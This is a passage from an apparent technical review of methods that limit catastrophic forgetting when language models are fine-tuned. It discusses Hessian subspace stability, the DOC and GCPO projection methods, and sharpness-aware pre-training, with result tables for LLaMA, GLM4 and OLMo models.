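Comparing the stiffest directions at successive training steps can be misleading, because a small step hardly changes them. If a direction turns by 0.01 radians per step, its overlap with the previous step's direction is 0.9999, but after 157 steps it is perpendicular to its original direction. *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (Liao and Kyrillidis, 2026) therefore divides the change in the directions by the distance the weights moved.

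In tests on three small image classifiers with ten classes, the space spanned by the nine stiffest directions (the outliers) became stable during training in two of the networks. It did not become stable in the third, which used batch normalization to rescale its internal signals, even though the overlap between the spaces at consecutive steps stayed close to 1. In the two stable networks, groups of 10, 15 or 20 directions were less stable than the nine. A method that protects more than the outliers may therefore have to track directions that move faster.

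How much the stiff directions move also depends on the training algorithm. In *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026) tracked the single stiffest direction in small networks that classified digits or clothing. It partly stabilized under SGD, but under Adam, the usual choice for language models, it ended up almost unrelated to where it had pointed earlier. A projection might still work under Adam, because two directions with similar eigenvalues can swap places without changing the space they span, and a method that protects both would be unaffected.

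Both studies trained networks from scratch on one task, but protecting old abilities depends on how the old task's sensitive directions rotate while the model learns something new.

### Refreshing the protected directions

In *Dynamic Orthogonal Continual Fine-tuning for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgettings*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2025) repeatedly computed the gradient for the same example while fine-tuning Llama-2. The gradient gradually stopped resembling the original gradient.

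Their method, DOC, updates the protected directions during training. It assumes that the old data are no longer available but that old and new tasks share most of their important directions, so it uses the new task's updates to estimate how the shared directions have moved. It then removes the protected directions from each new gradient. The table shows results for LLaMA-7B after training on a series of text-classification tasks.

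| Method | Average accuracy on all tasks | Average change on earlier tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 66.4% | −14.6 |
| DOC with frozen directions | 69.1% | −8.8 |
| O-LoRA | 76.5% | −1.9 |
| DOC | 77.7% | −0.6 |

Freezing the directions removed most of DOC's benefit. But the frozen version stopped updating them after the first 10% of each task's training steps, so it may have missed some directions as well as letting others go out of date. O-LoRA, which keeps each task's LoRA matrices perpendicular to those of earlier tasks, also uses fixed directions and did almost as well as DOC, so fixed directions can work if the developer chooses them well.

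Refreshing can also weaken protection, as it did with SST, probably because the changed weights no longer fully reflect the model's original abilities.

### Spikes of overlap during reinforcement learning

*GCPO* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked at single updates during reinforcement learning instead of the total change. It measured the share of each update's squared size that involved the leading singular directions of the original weight matrices, on the input side, the output side or both, and subtracted the share expected for a random update.

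On average, 93.8% of the update lay outside the leading directions in Qwen3-8B and 97.7% in GLM4-9B. A random update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with eight leading directions on each side would lie 99.6% outside them, so these high shares do not by themselves show that training avoids the leading directions.

The averages also hid short spikes of overlap, which often came before a fall in accuracy. To test whether overlap causes harm, the team took one update from training Qwen3-8B on a tool-use task and enlarged its overlapping part while keeping the size of each layer's update the same. Accuracy fell as the overlapping part grew and rose when the team removed that part. A comparable change in random directions did much less harm. This is good evidence that overlap was harmful in that update, but it does not prove that the spikes caused the later falls in accuracy.

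GCPO (Geometrically Constrained Policy Optimization) prevents such overlap with a two-sided projection like SST's, but it protects only eight directions on each side of every matrix and calculates them once, from the original weights. The next table shows results for GLM4-9B after reinforcement learning on mathematics, with GRPO as the standard algorithm.

| Method | Mathematics | Tool use, without training on it |
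|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.5% | 42.5% |
| GRPO | 59.4% | 27.5% |
| GRPO with LoRA | 72.3% | 43.1% |
| GCPO | 74.6% | 43.4% |

GCPO also uses LoRA with the same rank, so the difference between the last two rows shows the effect of the projection. The projection added 2.2 points in mathematics but only 0.2 in tool use, so LoRA accounts for nearly all of the preserved tool-use ability. In Qwen3-8B, the projection added 1.6 points in mathematics and 0.9 in tool use.

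GCPO's fixed projection kept training stable throughout, which is evidence against the claim that projection protects only at the start. But Yang and colleagues did not test refusals, and the leading singular directions are only a proxy for the sensitive ones.

### Pre-training for lower curvature

Another approach is to make the model less sensitive before fine-tuning, which Watts and colleagues did with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each training step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. A move of 0.05 from the minimum raises a loss of 50x² by 0.125 but a loss of 0.00005y² by only 0.000000125, so training on these nearby losses favours weights where the loss has less curvature.

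The team pre-trained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them on computer code. Among models that learned the code equally well, the loss on text like the pre-training data rose by 0.5 with AdamW and by 0.1 with SAM, which is 80% less forgetting. SAM reduced the curvature in the direction the weights moved during fine-tuning, and the quadratic formula was more accurate for the SAM models.

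They also took OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with either SAM or the usual method. SAM reduced forgetting by 31% and 22% when they later fine-tuned the model on two mathematics data sets, and by 35% on a set of general instructions, but it did not help on music data. SAM also reduced the damage from 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight with less precision, by 40%. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model was slightly worse, with an average benchmark score of 42.9 against 43.2 for the usual method.

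SAM roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step. Using it only for the last 10% of pre-training kept much of the benefit in the 60-million-parameter models and added about 10% to the total compute. Higher learning rates during pre-training also reduced forgetting, even when they made the original model slightly worse. These methods don't require developers to know the later task or track any directions, and they can be combined with methods that do. Models pre-trained with SAM and fine-tuned with EWC forgot less than models that used EWC alone.
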